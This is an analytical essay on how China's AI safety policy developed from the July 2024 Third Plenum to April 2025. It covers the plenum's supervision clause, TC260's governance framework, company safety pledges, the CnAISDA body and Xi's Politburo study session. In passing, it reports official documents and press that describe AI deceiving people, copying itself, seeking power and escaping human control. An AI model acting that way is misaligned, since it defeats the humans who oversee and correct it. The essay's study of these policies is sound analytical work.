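The Central Committee held its Third Plenum from 15 to 18 July 2024. This meeting takes place roughly every five years and sets the direction of economic and social policy. The committee adopted a decision of 60 numbered paragraphs, which the Party published on 21 July. Trivium China's *300 reforms for the next five years* (2024) counts more than 300 reform measures in the decision. One of these was a domestic instruction on AI safety, which the Global AI Governance Initiative had lacked.

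In Chinese the instruction is twelve characters long: 建立人工智能安全监管制度. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, translates it literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The official English version, the CPC Central Committee's *Resolution on Further Deepening Reform Comprehensively to Advance Chinese Modernization* (2024), is a little softer: "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". (CPC is the Party's own English abbreviation.)

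The Party's institute for history and literature made that translation. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) points out that translators of some earlier documents had used "security" for *anquan*, so "safety" may have been a deliberate choice. But the Chinese word had not changed, and two Chinese economists who wrote about the clause in January 2025 used "security" in their English title.

The clause on AI safety supervision is in the chapter on national security, in the same sentence as a call to strengthen cybersecurity. The document deals with generative AI separately, in the chapter on culture.

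| | AI safety | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter | XIII, national security | X, culture |
| Paragraph | 51, public security governance | 40, cyberspace governance |
| Chinese text | 建立人工智能安全监管制度 | 完善生成式人工智能发展和管理机制 |
| Official English | "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" | "improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative artificial intelligence" |
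| Other subjects in the paragraph | Disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drugs, biosafety, cybersecurity | Online content, news and public opinion, protection of minors |

The drafters also chose a different verb for AI safety. They wrote that China would "establish" (*jianli*) a system for supervising it, while for every other subject in paragraph 51 they wrote that China would "improve", "strengthen" or "raise" something it already had. They used "improve" for generative AI, which the CAC's Interim Measures had covered since August 2023. They evidently thought that China already managed generative AI but did not yet have a system for supervising AI safety. NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024) reports that Xi told the drafters to leave out general measures and reforms already under way. They did not always follow this instruction, but it is another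 reason to take "establish" literally.

Paragraph 3 of the decision sets a deadline of 2029, the 80th anniversary of the People's Republic, for all the reforms. This gave officials five years to set up the AI safety supervision system, with no interim deadlines. The Central Committee did not name a ministry to do it or say whether it required a law. NPC Observer, which follows China's national legislature, found that the decision names seven laws for passage or revision, including a finance law and an environmental code, but not an AI law. Shen Chunyao, a senior legislative official, said after the plenum that many other measures would also need legislation, so an AI law remained possible. Regulators could also meet the deadline with standards and ministry rules.

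### What the study guides add

Party members study a plenum's decision for months afterwards, using official guides. *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk by Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, describes study materials that Xi co-edited with other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership body. According to the section on AI, officials should emphasise forward-looking prevention and reduce the risks as far as possible. The section also refers favourably to the European Union's AI legislation, the international AI safety summits and some American safety standards.

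The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) quotes stronger lines from a guide that Xi reportedly edited. According to the guide, China should "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety", AI must always be controllable because it will determine "the fate of all mankind", and regulators should act before harm occurs. Concordia AI's summary of the guide likewise states that development must not sacrifice safety.

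None of these accounts names the official who wrote the AI passage. Xi's role as an editor suggests that the passage was reviewed at the highest level, but doesn't show that he wrote it. The passage also ranks below the decision, because the Central Committee adopted only the decision's wording. Still, Xi's editorship probably gave enough protection to anyone who wanted to quote the passage.

Advocates of regulation could now answer the science minister's slogan about development by citing the sentence about growth, which came from a book the general secretary had edited. They could not use the sentence to argue for less development, since the guide opposed only growth that sacrificed safety.

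The phrase about the fate of mankind is nearly the same as one that Chinese diplomats addressed to other governments in 2023. The preamble to the Initiative, published in Chinese by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *全球人工智能治理倡议*, describes the governance of AI as bearing on the fate of all humanity. By the summer of 2024, the Party was teaching the phrase to its own officials.

Other official commentary was less clear. Sheehan describes an explainer published with the decision that covered AI's effects on employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but did not explicitly mention the extreme risks that worry Western safety researchers. A later opinion piece in the People's Daily, the Central Committee's newspaper, came much closer to their concerns, discussing the dangers of large models and calling for research into "frontier safety technology".

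The propaganda and organisation departments had their own guide, *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, published by Study Press and Party Building Books Publishing Press. In its answer on supply chains, the guide calls for more "independent controllability" in chips, machine tools and basic software, meaning less reliance on foreign suppliers. Officials who read both books would therefore have seen "controllable" used in two quite different senses.

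### Catastrophic risk or information control

Foreign analysts disagreed about what the Central Committee meant. The Economist called the plenum Xi's "clearest signal yet" that he took the fears of AI "doomers" seriously, and stressed that the decision listed AI risks alongside biohazards and natural disasters.

Sheehan saw growing evidence that Chinese scientists and officials shared Western concerns about catastrophic risk, but he drew a narrower conclusion from the clause itself. Judging by the other subjects in paragraph 51, he thought the leaders had in mind large-scale threats to public safety, such as disasters and epidemics, and he was confident they did not mean the content chatbots produce. In an interview with China Media Project, he called the clause the first direct reference to AI safety, in the sense of public safety, in such a senior document. He thought it was unclear which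 risks the leaders meant and what kind of supervision they wanted.

Others saw the plenum mainly as an extension of Party control. *Understanding Xi Jinping's 'reform and opening up'*, published by the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, identifies control "in all fields" as the plenum's main theme and notes that national security had its own chapter for the first time. In August, the minister of public security quoted Xi's demand that political security come first. The argument about Party control concerns the decision as a whole, but China Media Project came close to applying it to AI in a September article. The article presented the safety system as part of the plan to improve the management of generative AI, which in practice largely means the CAC's control of content.

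The text does not support treating the two clauses as one. They are eleven paragraphs apart, in different chapters, and they use different verbs and appear alongside different topics. If the drafters had wanted only tighter control of what chatbots say, paragraph 40 would have been enough.

The sceptics have a stronger case when the chapter is read as a whole. It opens with Xi's "holistic approach to national security", a doctrine that includes political security, and the AI clause is in the same sentence as cybersecurity, one of the CAC's main responsibilities. The wording would allow a regulator to use the new system against politically harmful output.

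The Economist's reading also goes beyond the text. The text lists AI with biosafety and disasters, as The Economist reported, but also with workplace accidents and food safety, which are serious but ordinary hazards. It does not mention extinction, loss of control or the most advanced models. Concordia AI later considered the clause vague compared with Xi's April 2025 call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

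The wording best supports a reading between these two. The Central Committee classed AI as a public hazard that needs supervision, as medicines and dangerous pathogens do, but did not specify which harms supervisors should look for. Paragraph 51 uses the same word for supervision, *jianguan*, in its clause on biosafety. An expert worried about catastrophic risk could reasonably claim that the AI clause covered it, but could not claim that the Party had said so.

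### Scientists and ministries on both sides

Chinese scientists were already arguing about these risks in public when the Central Committee met. At the World AI Conference two weeks earlier, Andrew Yao proposed working towards "provably safe AGI". He and Zhou Bowen, who was making his first public appearance as director of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for research effort to shift rapidly towards safety. The Economist reports that Yao also ranked AI above nuclear and biological weapons as a threat to human existence. Zeng Yi thought AGI would eventually see people as people see ants.

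Gao Wen, who had lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, told the same conference that AGI was a distant possibility. He still took the danger seriously and disagreed with Yao mainly about timing. In 2021 he had co-written a paper on AI that improves itself until it far surpasses human intelligence, concluding that without enough countermeasures the result would "inevitably be catastrophic".

Zhu Songchun, a Party adviser who directs a state-backed programme to build AGI, wanted China to develop AI faster. He compared AI's importance to that of "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Mao-era programme that produced China's nuclear weapons and first satellite. Not all company leaders agreed. At a Beijing conference in June, the head of the start-up Baichuan Intelligence compared AGI's potential to cause human extinction to that of nuclear bombs.

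Xi wrote to Yao that month and praised his work on AI. The Economist treats the letter as a sign of the safety camp's influence but does not report that Xi mentioned Yao's warnings. Yao had also built up China's best-known computer science programme, which could by itself explain the letter.

The government was divided as well. According to The Economist, the industry ministry told researchers to test models for threats to humans, while the science ministry and the economic planners favoured faster development. Most security officials thought falling behind the United States was the greater danger. The dispute held up the national AI law. In May the State Council still listed the law as in preparation, but on 11 July, days before the plenum, the official responsible for drafting it warned against putting either safety or expediency first. Concordia AI understood that legislative officials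 that month preferred existing rules and minor legislation to a single comprehensive law.

These disagreements may explain why the clause is so short. Yao's supporters and Zhu's could both accept a promise to set up a supervision system by 2029, as long as it left open what the system would supervise and which ministry would run it.

### The first AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* in September 2024, less than two months after the plenum. The framework is not binding and is addressed mainly to companies. China Media Project called it a roadmap, or even a wish list.

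The framework divides the risks into two groups. The first covers faults in the technology itself, such as decisions that nobody can explain, invented answers and "poisoned" training data. The second covers harms from how people use AI, including crime, leaks of state secrets and racial or gender discrimination.

Three of the risks in the framework are ones that safety researchers associate with frontier AI:

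- misuse of AI to create biological dangers
- misuse of AI for cyberattacks
- loss of control, in which AI acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and competes with humans for control

TC260's experts wrote only that they could not rule out AI trying to take power from people, and they put this scenario at the end of a long list. Even so, a committee that answers to the internet regulator had now described it.

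The list also includes threats to "ideological security", the "malicious" blocking of AI supply chains by other countries, and changes in traditional attitudes to work, childbirth and education. The committee put catastrophic risk and information control in the same document, so neither group of foreign analysts was wrong about Chinese regulators' concerns. The plenum clause was worded broadly enough to cover both.

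The countermeasures include research on explainable AI, a system for tracking and sharing reports of safety incidents, labels for AI-generated content, and international cooperation on safety standards. Some are unrealistic, such as advising the public to read service agreements carefully.

The plenum probably did not cause TC260 to take up frontier risks, since TC260's experts had written about them five months earlier. In February 2024, the committee issued a technical document on generative AI, the final version of an October 2023 draft that listed 31 risks. Ng notes that the February text added a recommendation to watch for long-term dangers, including deception, self-replication, self-modification, and help with cyber, biological or chemical weapons. It contained no specific tests for them. When TC260 began turning the document into a national standard in May, the first draft did not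 specify these risks. The September framework covered them again in much more detail, which the plenum may have encouraged.

The binding rules hardly changed. In 2024, developers registered 238 generative AI services under the 2023 Interim Measures. To register, they had to give regulators access before release and test their models against a bank of questions, mostly about political content, discrimination and commercial violations. On 12 August, the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, told Xinhua what the plenum meant for his field. According to the summary in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, he spoke first of developing China's own large models and computing power, then of guiding their use, and finally of maintaining safety "bottom lines" through standards.

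Most of the early follow-up was in standards. In January 2025, TC260 proposed a list of future standards, including some on loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* also found references to AI safety in new government plans for public safety and emergencies, the same policy area as paragraph 51. In September 2025, TC260 issued version 2.0 of the framework, which Sheehan and Singer saw as showing growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Later that year, the legislature added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, but it still had not passed a general AI law.

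### What experts could propose at home

After the plenum, Chinese experts who wanted an AI safety regulator could present it as a way to carry out a task the Central Committee had set.

*Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China* (Zhang and Li, 2025) takes its title from the plenum's phrase. Zhang and Li are industrial economists at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and a Beijing university journal published their article in a section on studying the spirit of the plenum. They argue that China needs a supervision system to deal with the risks of AI, and that it would also remove institutional obstacles and release new sources of growth. Government regulators would lead the system, with help from markets and communities. By treating supervision as part of economic reform, Zhang and Li answer in advance the officials who feared that safety rules would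 slow the industry.

A more alarming scenario could also appear in state-supported research at a Party institution. Weng (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From second-order control to fourth-order avoidance"), uses Chernobyl as a metaphor for a possible AI accident. Weng was a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, and a state-funded project on national security law supported the work. Weng proposes safety thresholds, planning for the worst case, and redundant systems that keep working when one part fails, and also considers how to keep the burdens of AI from passing to later generations. Weng submitted the article on 9 April 2025, about two weeks before Xi spoke to the Politburo on AI, so that session cannot have prompted it. Whether the plenum did is less certain, because the abstract starts from "bottom-line thinking", an older Party phrase for preparing for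 the worst, and does not mention the plenum's decision.

The People's Daily also printed a full page of three expert essays on AI oversight in November 2024. One warned that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, might interact unpredictably, as in a stock market "flash crash", or manipulate users' emotions. But Xinhua had published an article in July about agents that deceive people and escape human control, so official media had not waited for the plenum's approval to cover such risks.

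Sheehan heard rumours throughout 2024 that leading figures in Chinese AI were lobbying for a national AI safety institute like those in Britain and the United States, and that the government was seriously considering it. Agreement was difficult because several agencies were competing to lead on AI governance. Shanghai's city government set up its own AI safety laboratory in July, and Beijing's did the same in September. In February 2025, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The Carnegie Endowment judged that this raised the standing of experts who seem genuinely worried about catastrophic risk.

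The clause helped least with legislation. Experts had drafted versions of an AI law that included extra supervision for the largest systems and exemptions for open-source models. They could now cite the Central Committee in support of the extra supervision, but officials who preferred small steps could cite it too, since standards are also a form of supervision.

### Why the clause left out cooperation abroad

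The Central Committee's AI clause does not mention other countries, most likely because a plenum decision assigns work to Party and state bodies inside China, and paragraph 51 is about domestic emergencies and accidents. Paragraph 53 covers security in foreign affairs, including regional security, Chinese investments overseas, foreign sanctions and China's part in "global security governance", but it does not mention AI. China already had an international position on AI in the Initiative, and the foreign ministry was in charge of promoting it.

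The omission is therefore weak evidence that the leaders opposed cooperation on AI risk, and the study materials suggest the opposite. A scholar who wanted China to learn from European law or take part in the safety summits could cite a section, co-edited by Xi, that described both favorably. TC260's call for cooperation on safety standards offered similar support, though it came from a much lower-ranking body. Both texts were more useful for arguing that China should compare rules with other countries than for proposing joint limits on AI.

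Chinese experts met foreigners both before and after the plenum, without a mandate from it. In April 2024, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation, launched a forum on AI and biology, which Concordia AI counts among the first discussions between Chinese and Western participants of the security risks of combining the two. In September, the Chinese scientists who signed the Venice statement asked for worldwide funding of safety research and better coordination of safety oversight within countries. Only the second request had a counterpart in the Central Committee's decision.

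Chinese diplomats, meanwhile, still put development first. At the UN in September, Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced an action plan on AI capacity-building, and in December China formed a "Group of Friends" on the subject. Neither the plenum nor the foreign ministry had linked the new domestic task of supervising AI safety to China's work abroad, so experts who wanted joint research on loss of control had to make that link themselves.

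The clause's place in the national security chapter could help or hinder Chinese experts who advocate international cooperation on AI safety. Sheehan notes that during the Cold War the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union to prevent accidental nuclear detonations, because each side was safer if the other had it. He argues that rivals can do this only once both recognise a common threat, and in August 2024 he thought China and the United States looked closer to that point than a year earlier. Chinese experts could cite the clause, which lists AI among threats to public safety, as a sign that China recognises such a threat. But officials in any country tend to keep national security information to themselves, and cooperation on AI safety would require them to share some of the most sensitive kinds, such as the results of dangerous-capability tests and reports of serious incidents.

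## Company pledges and a Chinese AI safety body, late 2024 to March 2025

### The Venice statement

The Third Plenum had told officials to supervise AI safety but left open whether China should work on it with other countries. Seven weeks later, several of China's best-known AI experts argued that it should. Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang met foreign colleagues in Venice from 6 to 8 September 2024 for the third International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to the organisers' report, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), they focused on how to enforce the red lines from the earlier dialogue in Beijing.

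Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* quotes the participants as writing that governments must recognise AI safety as a "global public good" because AI risks are global. In economics, a public good benefits everyone, including those who did not pay for it, so each country is tempted to leave the cost to others. Treating AI safety this way gives rival governments a reason to share the cost of safety research while they compete over the technology.

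The scientists had already used the phrase in Oxford, but in Venice they added new proposals for governments. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asked states to encourage AI safety institutes, prepare for AI emergencies, adopt a framework for assuring that models are safe, and support independent research on ways to verify safety claims.

Chinese institutions circulated these ideas at home months before Xi used a similar phrase in April 2025. The Tsinghua institute where Zhang works reported the call on its website as *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), with "global public good" in the headline. Concordia AI found a more telling case in a journal overseen by a state cybersecurity body, where researchers at Zhongguancun Laboratory wrote about TC260's new framework. They quoted the Venice warnings and called catastrophic AI risks "unknown unknowns",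 which put the scientists' views before Chinese cybersecurity officials.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Xi and President Biden met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) give this commitment in identical English, so diplomats had probably agreed on the wording in advance. After the Geneva talks in May, by contrast, each government had stressed its own complaints.

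An American official told reporters in Lima that the two countries had never made such a statement before, according to an American Presidency Project transcript. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* adds that China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks for months. But the promise required little change from either government, because neither had shown any wish to let a machine make the decision. Neither account of the meeting mentions a way to check compliance, and Biden had only two months left in office.

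The sentence was still useful to Chinese experts who wanted direct talks with Washington. Xi had made a joint commitment with an American president, outside the UN, on a specific danger from AI. In the Xinhua report by Han and Yang, he also named AI, along with climate change, as a global challenge that the two countries needed to tackle together. At the same meeting he complained about American technology controls. A Chinese scholar could therefore propose more narrow agreements like this one without contradicting Xi, but could not easily suggest that China stop objecting to the controls.

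### Seventeen companies and six pledges

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary AI Safety Commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance. The Alliance is an industry body guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and it works closely with the ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, as well as the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. Moonshot, another leading start-up, was not among the first signatories.

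The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), available in English, contains six pledges. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data, secure their infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and research frontier safety. The last pledge covers "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots.

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, concludes that the drafters took the idea from the AI summit in Seoul seven months earlier, because the language is similar and sometimes identical. The companies at that summit had signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The two texts differ most on what a company must do when a model proves dangerous.

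| | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First signatories | 16 companies, one of them Chinese (Zhipu AI) | 17 companies, all Chinese |
| Limits on risk | Thresholds beyond which a severe risk is intolerable | "Realistic safety risk baselines", not explained further |
| If a model exceeds the limit | No development or deployment unless safeguards reduce the risk | No specific pledge |
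| Published plan | A safety framework, due by the next summit in France | General disclosure of safety measures and model limitations, with no deadline |
| Security | Protection of unreleased models against theft | Detailed pledges on training data, user data, software and hardware |
| Open-source models | No specific pledge | "Appropriate" safety measures |

Singer suggests that the Chinese drafters left out red lines because the government wanted to promote AI and avoid the impression of another crackdown like the pandemic-era one on technology companies. This explanation fits the preamble, in which the companies promise that a high level of safety will support "high-quality development", a standard Party phrase for economic policy.

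The organisers of the Seoul commitments had approached several Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu AI signed. Singer sees this as typical of Chinese institutions, which often launch a domestic version of a foreign idea, in Party language, before they accept the international one. The pledge uses the Party's vocabulary but does not mention Xi or the Third Plenum, so its drafters did not claim to be carrying out a particular instruction.

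The ministry's involvement gave the pledges more weight than their voluntary status suggests. In 2019 and 2020, the same alliance had produced recommendations and an industry pledge that later became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. CAICT also asked the signatories to report on their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025. Concordia AI notes that CAICT referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies. Both policies are built around thresholds of dangerous capability, so CAICT was pointing the companies to something the pledge lacked.

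Compliance is harder to judge. MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments just before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025), bringing the number of Chinese signatories to three. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that none of the three had done what it promised by October 2025, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. It also reports that DeepSeek was missing from a slightly expanded version of the domestic pledges in July 2025. A reader disputes this in a comment under the article, describing the July document as a plan for future work and saying that DeepSeek and others had disclosed that month how they were carrying out the original pledges.

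### Ding Xuexiang's "gray rhino"

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against an AI race at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump returned to the White House. Ding is one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee and heads the Party's commission on science and technology. He gave the warning in answer to a question after his speech, and such an answer carries much less authority than a Party document.

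*Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), an official English account from the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, reports Ding's warning that if countries fell into "disorderly competition" over AI, it would become a "gray rhino", a large and visible danger that people neglect. He said China would not take part in excessive competition. He compared safety to a car's brakes, without which no driver dares to accelerate. He also praised the UN's record on nuclear safety and biosecurity and wanted it to play the central role in AI too.

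According to Concordia AI, no official had used either phrase about international AI competition before. It also says that officials seldom call a specific risk a gray rhino, and that they did so in finance around the time they took concrete action. That precedent does not easily apply to AI competition, because Chinese regulators can act on Chinese banks by themselves but cannot end a race between countries on their own.

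Scientists at Oxford had called for an end to "reckless competition" in 2023. When Ding made a similar point, it became much safer for Chinese experts to describe the race as a danger. But he pointed to the UN for a solution, and he presented China as a country that already had sound rules and was developing AI mainly to modernise its economy. Experts who blamed Washington for the race could quote all of this, but those who thought Chinese companies were also moving too fast could use only what he said about brakes.

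### How the founders built CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) began work in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The most detailed account is a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer and colleagues, based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. They could not establish which part of the government had backed the body, and they infer the leaders' motives from circumstantial evidence. Singer also convenes unofficial talks between American and Chinese AI experts. Such contacts help a researcher learn how CnAISDA's founders worked, but may also incline him to rate their influence highly.

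The study gives most credit to Yao, Xue, Zeng Yi and Fu Ying. Yao brought scientific prestige and Fu brought diplomatic experience. Xue linked the group to the State Council, which he advised, and Zeng linked it to the UN, where he had served on an advisory body on AI.

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and some Chinese experts wanted an equivalent that could hold talks with them. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea in reply to Max Tegmark, an American physicist who campaigns on AI risk. After the plenum in July, rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai began to present themselves as the future national institute. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the UN that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", but no official announcement followed for months.

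The founders eventually chose to link existing institutions instead of creating an agency. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists eight members:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
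- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, both under the industry ministry

Singer and colleagues think this design spared the government from choosing a winner among the rivals. Canada, France and India had also built their institutes as networks, so the Chinese founders had foreign models. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, by a participant in several side events, is less charitable. It suggests that Chinese institutions lacked a clear leader on AI safety and that the government had not decided what it wanted. The two readings are compatible, since a network is convenient for a government that has not made up its mind.

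The design also suited leaders who put growth first. CnAISDA had no power to test or restrict Chinese models, so it did not threaten any company. The information industry centre, which had little background in AI safety, may have joined to speak for the development side. The name also varied by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

### The Paris launch

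CnAISDA introduced itself on 11 February at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (2025), which Xue heads, helped to organise the event and described it in *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event*. Xue told the audience that the association would help to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative and represent China in dialogue with safety institutes around the world.

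Xi's 2023 Initiative does not mention safety institutes, and its drafters had favoured the UN. Xue was using it to justify a body that would work largely outside the UN. In its launch document, which Singer and colleagues reprint, the association made the UN the central platform for consultation but also gave safety institutes an active part in discussing common risks. The association repeated the Initiative's concern about terrorists and organised criminals but went much further on advanced AI. It wanted countries to be able to curb the spread of dangerous models, and scientists and governments to agree on red lines.

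The English version also calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version mentions the same risks but calls only for early warning, not thresholds. The Chinese companies had also left out thresholds. Evidently, Chinese experts could more easily mention human extinction in an officially backed document than propose a fixed limit on Chinese developers.

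The speakers were careful not to oppose growth. Shen Weixing, a Tsinghua law professor, argued that security exists to create good conditions for innovation and should not be an excuse to sacrifice development. According to the organisers' summary, Yao praised DeepSeek's low-cost models and spoke of "many risks and challenges", far milder language than he had used in Shanghai the previous July.

Fu presented CnAISDA at another event in Paris and in the South China Morning Post. She wrote that it had government support and asked the leading AI powers to keep cooperation on catastrophic risks separate from their other disputes. She also defended open-source models against Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the Beijing red lines with her, arguing that outsiders can find faults in such models more easily. Support for open source was a long-held Chinese position, and it suited an industry that had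 just gained worldwide attention with DeepSeek's open-source R1 model.

The official delegation was much more senior than the one at Bletchley. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended as Xi's special representative and cited the Initiative in his speech. China signed the summit's final statement, while the United States and Britain refused. Chinese state media covered CnAISDA widely, but Concordia AI noted that no government representative had yet publicly endorsed it.

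### What the association lacked

At its launch CnAISDA had no staff, research team or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had more than 100 full-time employees and about £50 million a year. The Chinese association's website was only in English and named ten experts without giving their roles, and its address and telephone number were Tsinghua's. Some of its members tested models for dangerous capabilities, but as separate institutions. Geopolitechs called the association a loose network without a secretariat.

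An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, later publicly confirmed that the government backed CnAISDA. But by October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues still found no dedicated staff or budget. It remained mainly a host for discussions. In July 2026 it brought more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants, including science officials from embassies, to a closed meeting at the World AI Conference, as Tsinghua's institute reported in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

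American policy limited what the Chinese AI safety body could do abroad. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the body's eight members, on its Entity List, which restricts trade with listed organisations. The list does not forbid conversation, but foreign researchers could not be sure when technical cooperation would become a forbidden transfer.

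### Permission from above or demand from abroad

One explanation for CnAISDA is that experts acted on permission from the leadership. The plenum encouraged people who wanted a safety institute and also influenced other policy writers. In a December 2024 essay, an office head at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank close to the security services, cited the plenum's decision and called AI safety a key area of work for the next five years. The office head recommended measures against the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction and an international body under the UN.

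But the plenum had asked for a system of supervision, and CnAISDA does not supervise anyone. If its founders had mainly been carrying out that instruction, they would have needed power over Chinese developers, or at least a budget for testing models. The discussion at the Beijing conference also came a month before the plenum.

Foreign demand explains much more of the association's design. In November 2024, ten governments, including the European Union, had formed an international network of safety institutes in San Francisco. China was not a member, although some Chinese experts attended individual sessions. DigiChina considered several reasons for China's absence, including slow bureaucracy and deliberate exclusion, and thought the lack of a Chinese institute was at least part of the cause. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese delegates believed the Biden administration had used the network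 to set testing standards without them. The association's English website, Paris launch and mandate to represent China fit this situation well. Singer and colleagues also think the government supported the association mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions.

Foreign demand does not explain why the association appeared only in February 2025, or why this group won. The idea, the rival candidates and even Zeng's version of the name had existed for months, but nobody could credibly claim to speak for China until the authorities allowed it. Most likely, foreign institutes created the need, the experts designed a body to meet it, and officials approved one that required little of them. The leaders could agree to this without sharing Yao's fears.

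The founders had signed in Venice as individuals. Approval let them offer foreign safety institutes a formal partner in Paris and discuss existential risk there on behalf of a Chinese body, but it gave them no comparable authority over AI companies in China.

### AI in the national emergency plan

On 25 February 2025, two weeks after the Paris launch, China published a national emergency plan to replace the one from 2005. Peking University's Institute of Urban Governance (2025) noted that the plan ranked high because the Central Committee and the State Council had issued it jointly. That made it a stronger instruction to officials than anything Ding said in Davos.

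The full text in Zhengzhou Daily (2025) mentions AI safety once, at the end of a long list of things that local governments and ministries should monitor, including floods, epidemics, food and drugs, unusual financial movements and data security. AI does not appear among the types of emergency or in the division of duties between ministries. The Cyberspace Administration of China would coordinate the response to a cyberattack that used AI, and the health commission would handle an engineered epidemic, but no agency has clear responsibility for an AI system that escapes human control.

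The drafters probably followed the plenum's similar list of public hazards. The Venice scientists had also asked for emergency preparedness, but they wanted countries to prepare together. The plan's only reference to international cooperation is to exchanges between emergency response teams.

On 28 February the Politburo held a study session on public safety, where Xi placed AI among the same hazards as the plenum had and called for prevention. Some general provisions in the emergency plan were useful to experts who worried about extreme risks. Under the plan, officials should raise the level of response quickly for unlikely but extreme events, and consult specialists. The plan does not define an AI emergency, so experts could propose their own definition and present it as help with a task officials already had.

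## The Politburo study session of April 2025 and the rest of that year

On 25 April 2025, two months after AI first appeared in China's national emergency plan, the Politburo held its second study session on AI. No other subject in science and technology has had two sessions, according to Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025). The first, in 2018, covered the state of AI and its trends. The official topic of the second was how to strengthen AI's development and supervision.

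### Four paragraphs on development, one on risk

Xinhua published its readout a day later, with six paragraphs of remarks by Xi. The first four are about development. Xi praised China's progress and told officials to face up to the gaps. He admitted that China was still weak in basic theory and core technologies, according to CSIS's bilingual *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025). He asked for breakthroughs in advanced chips and basic software, and wanted scientists to use AI to change how they do research.

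He then turned to applications, where he thought China had an advantage because of its plentiful data, complete range of industries and huge market. He said companies should lead this work and promised to help them through tax policy, government procurement and intellectual property rules. He also wanted schools to teach AI at every stage and researchers to have better career support.

The paragraph on risk has two sentences. Xi first said that AI brings unprecedented opportunities but also "unprecedented risks and challenges". The Chinese text describes the opportunities as *qiansuoweiyou* (never existing before) and the risks as *qiansuoweiyu* (never encountered before). He then told officials to speed up work on laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical guidelines. He also told them to build systems for technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, so that AI stays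 safe, reliable and controllable.

In the closing paragraph, Xi said AI could be an "international public good". He called for broad cooperation and help for the Global South (mainly the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America). He also wanted countries to align their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and to agree soon on a global framework.

| | October 2018 | April 2025 |
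|---|---|---|
| Lecturer | Gao Wen, Peking University | Zheng Nanning, Xi'an Jiaotong University |
| Description of the risks | "Potential risks" | "Unprecedented risks and challenges" |
| Tasks for officials | Analyse and prevent risks; study legal, ethical and social issues; write laws and ethical principles | Write laws, policies, application rules and ethical guidelines faster; build monitoring, warning and emergency response systems |
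| Words next to "safe, reliable and controllable" | The people's interests and national security | The three new systems |
| International cooperation | None | A full paragraph, mainly on development and common standards |

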